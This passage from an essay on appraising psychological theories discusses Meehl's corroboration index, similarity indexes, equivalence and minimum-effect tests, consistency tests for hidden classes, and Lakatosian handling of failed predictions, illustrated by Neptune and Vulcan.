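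In 1992 Meehl described a rescaled version of the index, based on the best and worst cases, that runs from 0 to 1. According to Nalborczyk, it gives a weak theory 0 and a strong theory 1. We can see what this kind of rescaling does by subtracting 0.5 from each score in the table and doubling the result. The successful vague prediction now scores 0, while the sharp theory scores 0.93 for a hit, 0.80 for the near miss and only 0.05 for the result of 70. These scores look much more sensible, but the worthless sharp theory still averages 0.44, well above the correct vague one. No rescaling that treats all scores alike can fix this, because it leaves them in the same order.

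The index is safer for comparing theories that make equally narrow predictions about the same quantity, because their intolerance is then equal and the theory with the closer prediction scores higher. Even then, we should compare a theory's score with what a guess would get, such as 0.72, rather than with zero.

When one prediction is narrower than another, a better measure is the share of the range that lies at least as close to the prediction as the actual result does. For the result of 120, this share runs from 105 to 120, or one sixth of the range. For the result of 70, it covers everything from 70 upwards, or five sixths. A hit by the sharp theory has a share of one thirtieth, and a hit by the vague theory has a share of one half. The near miss therefore still beats the vague success, but the result of 70 now comes last. This ranking also fits Meehl's demand that a theory should earn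 credit from results that would be a strange coincidence if it were false. The result of 70 would not be a coincidence, because a worthless theory would do at least as well five times in six.

This calculation gives near misses slightly too much credit, because nobody chose the interval from 105 to 120 until the result was known. A theory that had predicted 105 to 120 in advance would deserve more credit for the same result.

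### Sampling error and Hogarty's simulations

*Predicted as observed?* (2022), an article in *Frontiers in Psychology*, quotes Meehl as saying he deliberately left significance tests and confidence intervals out of the index. He wanted to compare the theory's prediction with the number obtained and leave sampling error to the statistician, so the index treats every observed value as exact. If a theory predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 and a study finds 0.2, the theory scores 0.90 whether the study had 20 people or 2,000. With 20 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.59, so the true correlation could easily be outside the predicted range. With 2,000, it runs from 0.16 to 0.24.

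Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, tested the index on simulated data. The simulations varied the precision of the prediction, its distance from the true population value, the sample size, the reliability of the measurements and the influence of a confounding variable.

Precision affected the index far more than accuracy did. In the IQ example, narrowing a successful prediction from "above 100" to "111 to 114" raises its score by 0.47. Missing by 6 points lowers the sharp theory's score by only 0.06, and the theory would have to miss by 43 points to lose what it gained from being precise. Hogarty wrote that a strong theory should score low if it is inaccurate, but on this scale that happens only when it is very inaccurate.

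Less reliable measurements lowered the index, as Hogarty had expected. Measurement error usually makes observed correlations weaker than the real ones, so it can pull a result away from a correct prediction. The confounding variable also biased the index, but in an unpredictable direction. For example, if social class gives the liturgical children an extra lead in colour naming, it could push the result into or past the interval that the stained-glass theory predicted.

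To Hogarty's surprise, sample size had almost no effect on the average index, although scores varied less in larger samples. Suppose a theory correctly predicts a correlation of 0.20. With 50 people, chance moves the observed correlation by about 0.11 on average, which is 5% or 6% of the range from −1 to 1, so the average index is about 0.95. With 5,000 people, the average is more than 0.99, an increase of about 0.05.

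Meehl complained in 1967 that larger studies help worthless directional theories to pass. Under the index they no longer help much, because a directional prediction on a symmetrical range can never score more than 0.50. But a larger study also no longer makes a wrong numerical prediction more likely to fail. A theory that predicts a correlation of 0.40 when the true value is 0.20 scores about 0.90 on average, whether the study has 50 people or 5,000. The index therefore loses most of the advantage Meehl admired in physics, where more precise data make it harder for a wrong theory to pass.

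### A ratio of predicted to observed

Several critics found the corroboration index too complicated, according to *Predicted as observed?*, which proposes a simpler *similarity index* for theories that predict a single value:

similarity = predicted difference ÷ observed difference.

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a difference in the wrong direction scores 0. The article counts any score from 0.80 to 1.20 as a provisional match. If the stained-glass theory predicted a lead of exactly 2 patches a minute, any observed lead between about 1.7 and 2.5 would match.

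The article uses the raw difference between the two averages because a theory normally predicts only that difference, not how widely individual scores vary. Psychologists more often report Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference by the standard deviation. If better testing conditions halved the standard deviation of the colour-naming scores, *d* would double even though the children's lead stayed the same.

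The article simulated 10,000 studies for each of 54 combinations of sample size and effect size to find out how often a correct prediction would match. Samples ranged from 20 to 1,000 people per group, and effects from 0.2 to 2 standard deviations. The second column below gives some of the results for 100 people per group.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Correct prediction matches, in the simulation | Correct prediction matches, if both averages vary by chance |
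|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 84% |

The simulated percentages look too high. The article set the control group's average at zero, and its percentages are close to what we would get if only the other group's average varied by chance. In a real study both averages vary, which gives the lower figures in the last column. With both varying, a study would need more than 5,000 people per group for a correct prediction of 0.2 to match 95% of the time.

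The formula leaves out sampling error, but anyone who uses it still has to consider the size of the study. A correct prediction of a small effect will usually fail to match in a study of ordinary size. A wrong prediction can also match often. With 100 people per group, a predicted effect of 1.0 matched in 36% of the simulated studies when the true effect was 0.8, and in 69% when it was 1.2. In the second case, more data would make a match even more likely, because 1.0 ÷ 1.2 is 0.83, which the article accepts as close enough.

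The similarity index has a clear advantage over Meehl's because a wildly wrong prediction fails instead of scoring 0.72. It also doesn't require anyone to choose a Spielraum. But without one, the index can't reflect whether the predicted value was surprising, so a theory that predicts the same number as all its rivals can still score a perfect 1.

It is also a form of percentage error, so it penalizes misses more heavily when the predicted effect is small. A theory that predicts 0.20 fails if the result is 0.15, while a theory that predicts 1.0 succeeds if the result is 1.2, even though the second miss is four times as large. A prediction of exactly zero, such as the prediction in physics that a particle and its antiparticle have no difference in mass, can't succeed at all, because the ratio is either zero or undefined.

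### Using the idea without the index

*Predicted as observed?* reports that psychologists have not yet taken up Meehl's central idea of leaving statistical variation out of the comparison between theory and observation, and that they still rely on confidence intervals, *t*-tests and Cohen's *d*. *When the Numbers Do Not Add Up* (2021) suggests a likely reason. Theories in psychology tend to be verbal and allow at best *ordinal* predictions, which put results in order without specifying how far apart they are. If a theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another, a correct prediction always earns 0.50 on a symmetrical range, so there is little point in calculating the closeness score.

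Meehl did not think anyone could settle the index's value by argument. He called it crude and doubted it was the best formula, but he wanted critics to try it on the history of science before rejecting it. They could choose small problems on which two theories had once competed, such as the structure of benzene, and calculate each theory's score at the point when researchers had done half the experiments they would eventually do. They could then check whether the scores predicted which theory would still be in the textbooks fifty years later. If an index didn't work even a little, he would start again.

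This is a fair answer to complaints that the formula is arbitrary, but the arithmetic still gives guessing a high score. A historical study might show that this fault seldom matters in chemistry, if competing theories there usually make equally narrow predictions. It would matter more in psychology, where one theory may predict a number and another only a direction.

A reader can still use Meehl's idea to judge a single result. Suppose the stained-glass theory predicts that the liturgical children will lead by 1.5 to 2.5 patches a minute, and they lead by 3. If differences of up to 5 patches either way seemed possible beforehand, any lead from 1 to 3 would have been at least as close to the prediction. That is a fifth of the range, so the near miss is only somewhat more impressive than correctly guessing the direction. Counting how often unrelated tests produce leads of 1 to 3 patches would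 again be a better guide than the range.

The confidence interval also matters, and the index ignores it. With 100 children in each group, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 5.8 patches, so the true lead could be inside the predicted interval or far outside it. With 1,000 in each group, it would run from about 2.1 to 3.9. The prediction could still be right, and if not, it is probably off by less than 1.5 patches.

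## Making a prediction riskier when the theory gives no exact number

According to the stained-glass theory, growing up among coloured windows sharpens attention to colour. Nobody can derive a number from that, so the theory doesn't predict a lead of 1.5 to 2.5 patches.

A psychologist whose theory gives no exact number can't simply switch to point predictions. But a prediction can be more specific than a direction without being a point prediction, and Meehl listed several possibilities in 1978. He suggested that significance testing, with its "soothing illusion of quantitative rigor", had discouraged psychologists from looking for them.

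### Between a direction and a number

A theory can yield a range if researchers combine it with numbers from elsewhere. Meehl conjectured that a single dominant gene produces schizotypy, a type of personality that develops into schizophrenia in about a quarter of the people who carry the gene. A patient's parents and siblings would each have about a 50% chance of carrying it. The theory doesn't cover test scores, but suppose that a certain sign on a psychological test appears in 80% of schizotypes and 10% of other people. Then 45% of these relatives should show the sign (½ × 80% + ½ × 10%). If estimates of the 80% varied from 70% to 90%, the prediction would be 40% to 50%. Geneticists have since found that a great many genes, each with a small effect, contribute to schizophrenia, so the conjecture was wrong, but researchers could test it against a number.

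A researcher with less information can predict a minimum effect. For example, if the psychologist thinks stained glass matters more than most other differences between families, the psychologist might predict that the liturgical children will lead by at least two patches a minute. That prediction rules out the small leads that background differences most often produce.

A theory that doesn't predict the sizes of differences may still predict the order of several groups. Suppose the psychologist ranks four kinds of church by how much coloured glass they have and predicts that the children's scores will follow the same order. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random guess would be right one time in 24. With 100 children per group and true gaps of two patches between neighbouring groups, a correct theory would get the observed order right about 77% of the time. A success would therefore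 multiply the odds that the theory is correct by about 18. Meehl also suggested predicting the order of the gaps, for instance that the biggest gap will be between the two plainest kinds of church.

This calculation fails if richer congregations buy more glass, because social class would then produce the same order that the theory predicts. The psychologist should look for churches that don't fit that pattern, such as rich congregations with plain windows.

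Predicting the shape of a curve can be just as risky. If some coloured glass sharpens attention but too much dulls it, the scores of five groups with increasing amounts of it should rise to a peak and then fall. The five scores can be ranked in 120 ways, and in only 6 do they rise steadily to the middle group and then fall steadily. The psychologist has to specify in advance that the middle group will score highest, because 16 of the rankings have a single peak somewhere, counting those that only rise or only fall.

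Meehl took an example from the early history of quantum theory. Wien's law, which concerns the energy that a hot cavity radiates at each wavelength, implied that the measurements for every temperature would fall on one curve if physicists rescaled them in a particular way. The theory gave no formula for the curve, but physicists could plot the points and see that they fell on a single curve.

A theory may also imply that several estimates of a quantity should agree, without giving its value. In chemistry, for example, a dozen ways of estimating the number of molecules in a fixed amount of a substance agree. Suppose that two methods estimate what proportion of patients are schizotypes. If each were equally likely to give any answer from 0 to 1, they would come within 0.10 of each other 19% of the time. Three such estimates would all do so less than 3% of the time. The methods must not share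 an error, though, because two questionnaires that both count shyness as schizotypy could agree closely and both be wrong.

The table compares the options for a worthless theory tested on a very large sample. It assumes that background differences in colour naming follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of two patches, and that all orders of the groups are equally likely.

| Prediction | Example | Chance of success by luck |
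|---|---|---|
| Direction | The liturgical children lead | 50% |
| Range | They lead by 1 to 3 patches | 24% |
| Minimum effect | They lead by at least 2 patches | 16% |
| Curve shape | Five groups peak in the middle | 5% |
| Order | Four groups finish in a stated order | 4% |
| Agreement | Three estimates of a proportion lie within 0.10 of each other | 3% |

A worthless theory satisfies the range more often than the minimum effect because leads of one or two patches are common, even though the range sounds more specific.

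### Meehl's checks on hidden classes

Meehl used agreement between estimates in his own research on detecting hidden classes of people. Suppose a group of patients includes some schizotypes, but nobody knows which patients they are. Schizotypes score higher on average on three tests, though the scores overlap too much for any one test to identify them. Within each class, the three tests are almost uncorrelated.

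Hardly any patients with very low scores on the first test are schizotypes, so the other two tests are almost uncorrelated among them. The same is true among patients with very high scores, because nearly all of them are schizotypes. Patients with scores in the middle are a mix of both classes, and since schizotypes tend to score higher on both of the other tests, scores on those two tests rise and fall together. Their *covariance*, which measures this tendency, is greatest around the score on the first test that best separates the classes. Starting from that peak, Meehl could estimate the proportion of schizotypes, each class's average score and spread, and the probability that a particular patient was a schizotype.

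The calculation can produce wrong numbers, for example if the tests are strongly correlated within each class. Meehl therefore worked out relationships that should hold if the estimates were right, and called them *consistency tests*. In one of these, the researcher takes two of the patients' tests and multiplies together the proportion of schizotypes, the proportion of other patients, and the gap between the two classes' averages on each test. The product should equal the covariance of the two tests among all the patients, which the researcher can calculate directly from the scores. If half the patients are schizotypes and the averages differ by four points on both tests, the covariance should be 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 × 4 = 4. If the method wrongly put the proportion of schizotypes at 80% but got the gaps right, the product would be only 2.56.

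Meehl and his former student Robert Golden tried four consistency tests on 600 simulated samples, 25 from each of 24 artificial populations. They knew the true values, so they could tell which samples gave misleading estimates. They counted an estimated proportion as accurate if it was within 0.10 of the truth, and set similar limits for the other estimates. They classed a sample as trustworthy if it passed all four tests.

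| | Passed all four tests | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates accurate | 336 | 36 |
| At least one estimate inaccurate | 0 | 228 |

The consistency tests classified 564 samples (94%) correctly. All 36 errors were false alarms, with no missed inaccurate samples (Meehl's "false negatives"). A researcher who trusted every sample would have been misled 38% of the time.

This is a good result, but nearly all the inaccurate samples came from nine of the populations, in which the method almost always failed. In one, the two classes had the same averages, and in another, the tests were strongly correlated within each class. The simulations therefore show that consistency tests can detect conditions in which the method doesn't work. They give little evidence on whether consistency tests would catch an occasional bad sample when the method usually works, because there were only about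 three such samples. Golden and Meehl had also used preliminary simulations to help choose how large a mismatch to tolerate.

Meehl knew that his simplified theory wasn't exactly true, so he checked only whether the estimates were too far off to use and didn't test the mismatches for statistical significance. In a 1983 paper, he also applied consistency tests to the completeness of the fossil record. But he had admitted in 1978 that it wasn't obvious how to derive such tests in areas of psychology that don't involve hidden classes, which include much of the research on personality and social behaviour.

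### The good-enough principle

In 1985 Serlin and Lapsley made tolerance a general rule, which they called the good-enough principle. A researcher who predicts a value should state, before the study, how far the true value could be from it and still count as agreeing with the theory. A larger study then won't necessarily reject a theory over a trivial error, but it is more likely to expose an error larger than the margin. Better data therefore make the test harder for a wrong theory to pass, as they do for the physicist in Meehl's 1967 paradox.

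For a directional prediction, the researcher also states a minimum size for the difference. Serlin and Lapsley considered what would happen if someone chose the direction at random and had perfect data. The theory would pass half the time when the true difference exceeded the minimum, and never otherwise. If one background difference in five were that large, a worthless theory would pass one time in ten, instead of one time in two without a minimum.

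A theory shouldn't pass merely because the study was too small to find anything wrong with it. Serlin and Lapsley therefore recommended putting the burden of proof on the theory. The null hypothesis becomes that the theory is wrong by more than the margin, and the theory passes only if the data reject that hypothesis. The margin is necessary because no sample can show that an average is exactly 10 and not 10.0001. Without it, a 5% test of the null hypothesis "the average is not exactly 10" would support a correct theory only 5% of the time.

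In their worked example, a theory predicts an average of 10, with a margin of half a standard deviation either way. A sample of 32 people has an average of 9.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.1, a miss of 0.18 standard deviations. An average this close would occur less than 5% of the time if the truth were outside the margin, so the theory passes. The corresponding confidence interval includes true misses of up to 0.47 standard deviations, just inside the margin of 0.5. With 32 people, an exactly correct theory would pass about 75% of the time. By the same calculation, it would pass more than 99% of the time with 100 people.

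Serlin and Lapsley wanted the width of the margin to reflect the state of the art, or the error in the best technique available in the field. But theories in a field with crude instruments would then get wider margins and easier tests. A margin of half a standard deviation can also be far too wide. If groups of schoolchildren hardly ever differ by more than that on any test, a theory that predicts no difference, give or take half a standard deviation, will almost always pass.

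Meehl advised comparing errors with the Spielraum, the range of results that seemed possible beforehand, which would expose this problem. He also applied "good enough" to theories. *Appraising and Amending Theories* quotes him as saying that a good-enough theory has "enough verisimilitude to warrant continued effort". A theory can predict a value within the margin without being good enough in this sense. If social class happens to give the liturgical children a lead of two patches, a prediction of two patches will pass even if stained glass has no effect.

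### Minimum-effect and equivalence tests

Researchers now have standard tests for both of Serlin and Lapsley's kinds of prediction. A *minimum-effect test* replaces the null hypothesis of no difference with one that the difference is no larger than a stated minimum. Suppose the psychologist predicts a lead of at least two patches, and the liturgical children lead by three. With 100 children per group, an ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.017, which is significant. The minimum-effect test gives 0.24, because a true lead of two could easily produce an observed lead of three. With 1,000 children per group, the minimum-effect test would give 0.013 for the same observed lead, and the prediction would pass.

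An *equivalence test* checks whether the true value lies inside a stated range. Drug regulators use it to decide whether a generic medicine reaches the bloodstream in nearly the same amounts as the original. Psychologists usually centre the range on zero, to show that an effect is too small to matter, but they could centre it on any value a theory predicts.

Suppose the psychologist predicts a lead of between one and three patches. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, and the prediction passes only if the lead is significantly above one and significantly below three. With 1,000 children per group, an observed lead of 2.1 passes, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.022. With 100 per group, no result could pass, because the observed lead would have to be both above 3.3 to rule out a true lead of one and below 0.7 to rule out a true lead of three. The psychologist would need more than 540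 children per group before even an observed lead of exactly two, the middle of the range, could pass.

This strict requirement prevents a theory from passing by default when the study is small. But failing the test in a small study doesn't refute the theory, because the result may be compatible with values both inside and outside the range.

Neither test shows that the result would have been unlikely if the theory were false. Yarkoni, in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, contrasts most psychology on this point with Einstein's 1907 prediction that gravity reddens light, which physicists later confirmed. Nobody had any reason to expect this reddening apart from Einstein's ideas about gravity. A lead of at least two patches would be much less surprising, because the children's social class could also produce it.

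### Several directional predictions at once

Lykken proposed in 1968 that researchers derive several separate predictions from a theory and test them all. The predictions can give directions rather than numbers, because a worthless theory would rarely get every direction right. Kukla defended this solution in 1990, and Leventhal later defended it against Meehl's criticisms, adding that a typical research design is complex enough to test several directional predictions at once.

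For example, the stained-glass theory might predict that the liturgical children's lead will be larger among older children, who have spent more years in church, and among those who go every week. It might also predict a larger lead in naming colours than in naming shapes. The psychologist could test all three predictions in one study.

The value of these successes depends on how often they would occur together without the theory. The table assumes that a correct theory always passes.

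| If the theory is worthless | Five successes multiply the odds by | Ten successes multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Each prediction has an even chance, independently of the rest | 32 | 1,024 |
| Common sense gets each direction right 80% of the time, independently | 3 | 9 |
| Each prediction has an even chance, but the results have a correlation of 0.5 | 6 | 11 |

In the last row, a group that is ahead on one test tends to be ahead on the others, for example because of social class. The calculation assumes that the differences follow bell curves. Lykken acknowledged in a footnote that tests of one theory are seldom strictly independent, because they often share assumptions and use the same people at the same time.

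The table also doesn't account for a correct theory sometimes failing a test. With 80% power, a correct theory passes five tests out of five only about a third of the time. A worthless theory with an even chance of getting the direction right passes each test 40% of the time. Five successes still multiply the odds by 32, but four successes and one failure multiply them by only about 5. Three successes and two failures count slightly against the theory.

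In 1978 Meehl imagined a review of "Fisbee's theory of the mind" that lists ten significance tests, seven of them favourable, and concludes that the theory is fairly well supported. He thought the three failures far outweighed the seven successes. Serlin and Lapsley disagreed because successful theories in physics have often survived many results that seemed to contradict them.

Whether seven successes and three failures count for or against a theory depends on the tests' power. If the ten tests are independent, each has an even chance of getting the direction right by luck, and each has 95% power, a correct theory should rarely fail. The record then divides the odds on the theory by about 9, so Meehl is right. If each test has only 80% power, the same record multiplies the odds by nearly 5, because a correct theory would often fail a few tests. A reader who knows only the score can't tell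 whether it supports the theory.

Lykken's solution works best when no single irrelevant factor would make all the predictions succeed. If children from richer families are better at naming everything, the liturgical children's class would put them ahead on both colours and shapes. The psychologist therefore learns more by predicting a lead on colours and none on shapes than by predicting a lead on five tests of colour.

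### The danger of invented precision

Lykken also estimated how strong a link one vague theory should predict. In Sapolsky's frog study, 61% of the patients who saw frogs had eating disorders, compared with 16% of the rest. Lykken guessed that half the patients with the supposed unconscious belief about birth would have an eating disorder, and that half of those who saw frogs would hold the belief. Of 100 patients who saw frogs, 50 would hold the belief, and 25 of those would have an eating disorder. At the usual rate of 16%, so would 8 of the other 50. The theory should therefore predict a rate of about 33%. Lykken argued that the observed 61% was so much higher that it might count against the theory instead of supporting it.

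But neither of Lykken's guesses comes from the theory. If 80% of the believers had eating disorders and 70% of the patients who saw frogs were believers, the predicted figure would be 61%, exactly what Sapolsky found. The exercise is still useful because it makes the assumptions explicit, and a researcher could try to measure the two rates. Until someone does, the theory's supporters can change the guesses whenever the prediction fails, so the test is less risky than it looks.

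Poor measures cause a similar problem. Meehl imagined two personality tests that each had a correlation of 0.40 with the trait it was meant to measure, which he considered better than usual in the field. Only about a fifth of the reliable variation in each test's scores would then reflect the trait. If a theory predicted that the two traits were related, and the tests had a correlation of 0.40 with each other, that correlation could come entirely from the other four-fifths. Meehl compared this to studying how sunlight affects the mating of birds by correlating the density of field mice with the incidence of human skin cancer. Narrowing the prediction from "positive" to "between 0.35 and 0.45" would not help much, because the correlation could still reflect something other than the two traits.

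A number may also apply only to the materials used in one study. Yarkoni discusses the claim that cleanliness makes people's moral judgements less severe. Researchers test it with a particular set of words that suggest cleanliness and a particular set of stories to judge. If the effect is 0.3 standard deviations with one set of stories, it may be 0.1 with another, and the claim gives no reason to expect either. In 2025, *Appraising and Amending Theories* recommended that social scientists predict ranges and curve shapes. It also advises them to define exactly which quantity they want to estimate, but concedes that it is unclear how to do this in practice.

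In *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues argued more generally that many psychologists test hypotheses too early, before they have the concepts, measures and background knowledge to connect a theory to a result. They said researchers should first define their concepts, develop valid measures, and find out how the things they measure affect each other and under what conditions.

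For the stained-glass theory, this would mean finding out how consistently children perform on the colour-naming test, how much time they spend in church, and how much groups of children usually differ on such tests. The psychologist could then use this evidence to predict a minimum effect or a range. This would take time, and someone would still have to decide what is worth measuring. That usually requires at least a rough theory, but such a theory can guide the choice of measurements long before it is ready for a serious test.

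Meehl would probably have agreed about the measures. He attributed the success of physics to rich mathematics and accurate instruments, and noted that physicists could be quite relaxed about their verbal definitions. He was less sure that psychology would ever have comparable mathematics. He thought it might be true, though depressing, that psychologists in some fields should confine themselves to modest generalisations from data. He noted that two of the most effective approaches in clinical psychology, statistical prediction and behaviour modification, used hardly any theory.

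## Finding out what a failed prediction refutes

Risky predictions often fail, and the researcher then has to decide what went wrong. The theory may be false. But the researcher also relied on measuring instruments, other theories and the assumption that nothing else interfered, and a problem with any of these could have made the prediction fail.

### The parts of a test

Meehl (2003) wrote the structure of a test as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

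(T · At · Ai · Cp · Cn) → (O1 ⊃ O2).

The dots mean "and", and the arrow means that the right side follows from the left. The right side reads "if we observe O1, we will observe O2".

Meehl's imaginary study illustrates what the letters stand for. A researcher falsely tells students that they failed an exam, then shows them ambiguous pictures and asks for a story about each. This is the Thematic Apperception Test, and psychologists score the stories for how much the characters seek company. Meehl did not specify the theory's prediction, so let us say that stress increases the wish for company more in extraverts than in introverts.

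| Part | In the exam study |
|---|---|
| T, the substantive theory | Stress makes extraverts want company more than it does introverts |
| At, the theoretical auxiliaries | News of a failed exam makes students anxious |
| Ai, the instrumental auxiliaries | The stories reveal how much a student wants company, and a questionnaire measures introversion |
| Cp, the ceteris paribus clause | The news has no other systematic effect on the stories, for example by making some students angry |
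| Cn, the experimental conditions | The researcher gave the false grade to the right students and treated everyone alike |
| O1, the first observation | Extraverts and introverts receive the false grade |
| O2, the second observation | Themes of company increase more in the extraverts' stories |

The categories overlap. The claim that news of a failed exam makes students anxious is psychological, but the news is also the researcher's instrument for producing anxiety. *Appraising and Amending Theories* notes that the line between the theory and its auxiliaries is not always clear either.

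Meehl thought the claims about the exam news and the picture stories were arguably as doubtful as the theory. The experimental conditions can go wrong too. A research assistant enthusiastic about the theory might notice that a student is anxious and, without meaning to, cut the story short.

The ceteris paribus clause allows students to differ in countless ways, as long as the differences don't systematically push the results in one direction, but it is still a bold assumption. Rubin (2025), in *The Replication Crisis is Less of a “Crisis” in Lakatos’ Philosophy*, quotes a passage in which Meehl pointed out that psychologists who accepted the clause literally would have to claim that they had already worked out everything else that affects behaviour. Meehl asked why, in that case, so many of them were still studying perception and learning.

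The inference from theory to prediction is also weaker than it looks. Meehl wrote that almost no predictions in soft psychology follow strictly from the stated premises. The researcher gets from "wants company" to "tells stories about friends" partly by common sense, without writing that step down, and the step could be the mistake.

### How much a failure counts against the theory

If the researcher observes O1 but not O2, she can conclude by modus tollens that at least one part of the formula's left side is false, but she can't tell which.

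The researcher should first make sure that the prediction really failed, since a small study can easily miss a true difference. Meehl said a philosopher could reasonably count adequate statistical power as one more auxiliary. He listed it separately because it has a special role in the social sciences and because he did not know how to express it as an auxiliary. He found it discouraging that only a minority of investigators mentioned power when designing or interpreting their studies.

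How much a real failure damages the theory depends on how trustworthy the other parts are. Suppose the theory starts with a probability of 50% and each of the other four parts has an independent probability of 80%, so the chance that all four are true is only 41%. Suppose also that the prediction succeeds if all five parts are true, and succeeds by luck half the time if any part is false. After a failure, the theory's probability drops from 50% to 37%, and that of each other part drops from 80% to 75%.

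If each of the other parts had a probability of 99% instead, the same failure would reduce the theory's probability to 4%. A physicist with thoroughly tested instruments can therefore come close to refuting a theory with one result, while the researcher with the picture stories can't. Better measures make a failure more informative, even if the prediction is no more precise.

### The steps of a Lakatosian defence

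Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, argued that when a prediction fails, scientists have to choose which theory to reject. He imagined astronomers testing a theory of gravity on planets that orbit a distant radio star. Nobody can see the planets, so the astronomers use a theory of radio-optics to work out their positions from radio signals. If the positions contradict the theory of gravity, the astronomers could reject either theory.

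Meehl put the options in order, in a passage quoted in *Appraising and Amending Theories*. In the exam study, a Lakatosian defence might go like this:

1. Question the observation. Someone who doesn't know which students received the false grade scores the stories again, and another laboratory repeats the study.
2. Question the instruments. The researcher checks whether students who tell stories about company also choose to wait with other people when they could wait alone.
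3. Question the ceteris paribus clause. If top students resent the grade and weak students are used to failing, as Meehl suspected, the predicted difference should still appear among average students.
4. Question the theoretical auxiliaries. The researcher measures whether the news made the students anxious at all.
5. Question the outer parts of the theory. The researcher might limit it to physical danger and keep the central claim that extraverts and introverts respond differently to stress.

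Newton took the first step in 1694, when he visited John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, and told him to reinterpret some of his data because they contradicted Newton's theory of the moon. Newton also taught him a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his figures. Lakatos recounts this in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). The defence was reasonable because the atmosphere affects every observation, including those that already agreed with the theory.

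Meehl offered his sequence as "friendly advice" and said that nobody had found clear-cut rules for choosing between the steps. In 1992, he compared most of scientific method to the general principles that lawyers distinguish from strict rules. The order is sensible as a default, since a scoring mistake affects one study, while a change to the theory affects all its predictions. But if the instruments are well tested and nobody knows whether the exam news causes anxiety, checking for anxiety first makes more sense.

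According to *Appraising and Amending Theories*, researchers most often change the ceteris paribus clause and the theoretical auxiliaries, especially when a prediction succeeds in some groups and fails in others. They then have to explain why the influence they blame for the failures did not also affect the successes. If anger about an unfair grade spoiled this study, it should also have affected earlier studies that used the same trick. Meehl used the word "gerrymandering" for applying such an explanation only where it helps.

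### Three kinds of ad hoc amendment

Another story from the Lakatos and Musgrave volume shows how long a defence can go on. A planet strays from the path that Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is pulling on it, but nobody finds one. The astronomer then proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the unseen planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so the astronomer blames a magnetic field for disturbing the satellite's instruments. When a second satellite finds no field, the astronomer proposes another explanation, or everyone forgets the matter.

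Lakatos concluded that even a theory as good as Newton's may not rule out any observable event. He therefore wanted to judge the amendments scientists make to save a theory, and he distinguished three ways an amendment can be ad hoc.

An amendment is ad hoc in the first sense if it predicts nothing new. For example, the researcher in the exam study might say that the students were in an odd mood that day, which explains the failure but predicts nothing else.

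An added hypothesis is ad hoc in the second sense if it makes new predictions but they all fail. The dust cloud and the magnetic field are examples. The claim that top students were angry about the grade would be another if the researcher measured their anger and found none.

The third sense covers amendments that make some successful predictions but have no basis in the theory's own principles. The researcher might notice that the predicted difference appears only among first-born students and restrict the theory to them. Even if the pattern recurs in the next sample, nothing about introversion explains why birth order should matter. If amendments didn't need some basis in the theory, a researcher could improve any theory by adding an unrelated prediction that is bound to succeed, such as the date of the next eclipse.

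Lakatos said that discussions with Meehl in Minneapolis in 1969 had improved this part of the essay. He suspected that most of the theorising Meehl and Lykken had condemned was ad hoc in the third sense. Their work also shows how easily a psychologist can avoid being ad hoc in the second sense. If the new predictions are only directional, each has up to an even chance of succeeding even when the amendment has no merit. After three worthless amendments, the chance that at least one has succeeded is as high as 87.5%.

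An amendment that is ad hoc in the third sense can still be valuable. Lakatos's example was the formula for heat radiation that Max Planck published in October 1900. Planck found it largely by looking for an equation that fitted the measurements. Within two months he derived it from the assumption that energy comes in small packets, and this became the starting point of quantum theory.

Lakatos applied these standards to a whole series of amendments, which he called a research programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes the result as a radical revision of Popper's way of separating science from non-science. A programme is *progressive* if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions succeed. It is *degenerating* if the amendments only accommodate known results or their new predictions keep failing.

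Lakatos required a research programme to make new predictions at every step but to succeed only occasionally, because a good programme may go through a long series of failures. He also held that scientists should not regard a theory as falsified until they have a better one that explains the old theory's successes and correctly predicts something more. These standards are so lenient that a supporter of a failing theory can nearly always say the next success is coming, so a programme's degeneration may become clear only in retrospect.

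### Neptune and Vulcan

Astronomers made the same amendment to save Newton's theory twice in the nineteenth century, and it worked only once.

By 1845, Uranus was about 2 minutes of arc from its predicted position, roughly a fifteenth of the moon's apparent width. The prediction assumed that astronomers knew of every body with a noticeable pull on Uranus. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier dropped this assumption, kept Newton's laws, and calculated where an unknown planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. The planets stay close to one great circle around the sky, so a random guess along it would come that close only about one time in 180.

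Le Verrier was less accurate about Neptune's distance and mass. He put the planet about 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, when the true figure is 30, and made it about twice as heavy as it is. He got its direction nearly right because the disturbance of Uranus revealed more about the direction of the pull than about the planet's distance.

In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the pull of the known planets could not fully explain the slow shift in the point where Mercury's orbit comes closest to the sun. It left 38 seconds of arc per century unexplained, which later astronomers corrected to 43. He proposed one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit. That same year, a country doctor reported a dark spot crossing the sun. Le Verrier calculated that this supposed planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, went around the sun in just under 20 days. But he estimated its mass at a seventeenth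 of Mercury's, far too little to account for the shift, so there would have to be other bodies too.

Astronomers searched for about 50 years. Two of them reported seeing such bodies during an eclipse in 1878, but nobody could confirm the sightings, and by 1908 photographs of eclipses had ruled out anything large enough. In November 1915 Einstein derived the missing 43 seconds of arc from his new theory of gravity.

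Nobody in 1859 could have told the two amendments apart by their form. Both times, the same astronomer used the same laws in the same way and told observers where to look. The second amendment proved to be ad hoc in Lakatos's second sense only because the search failed.

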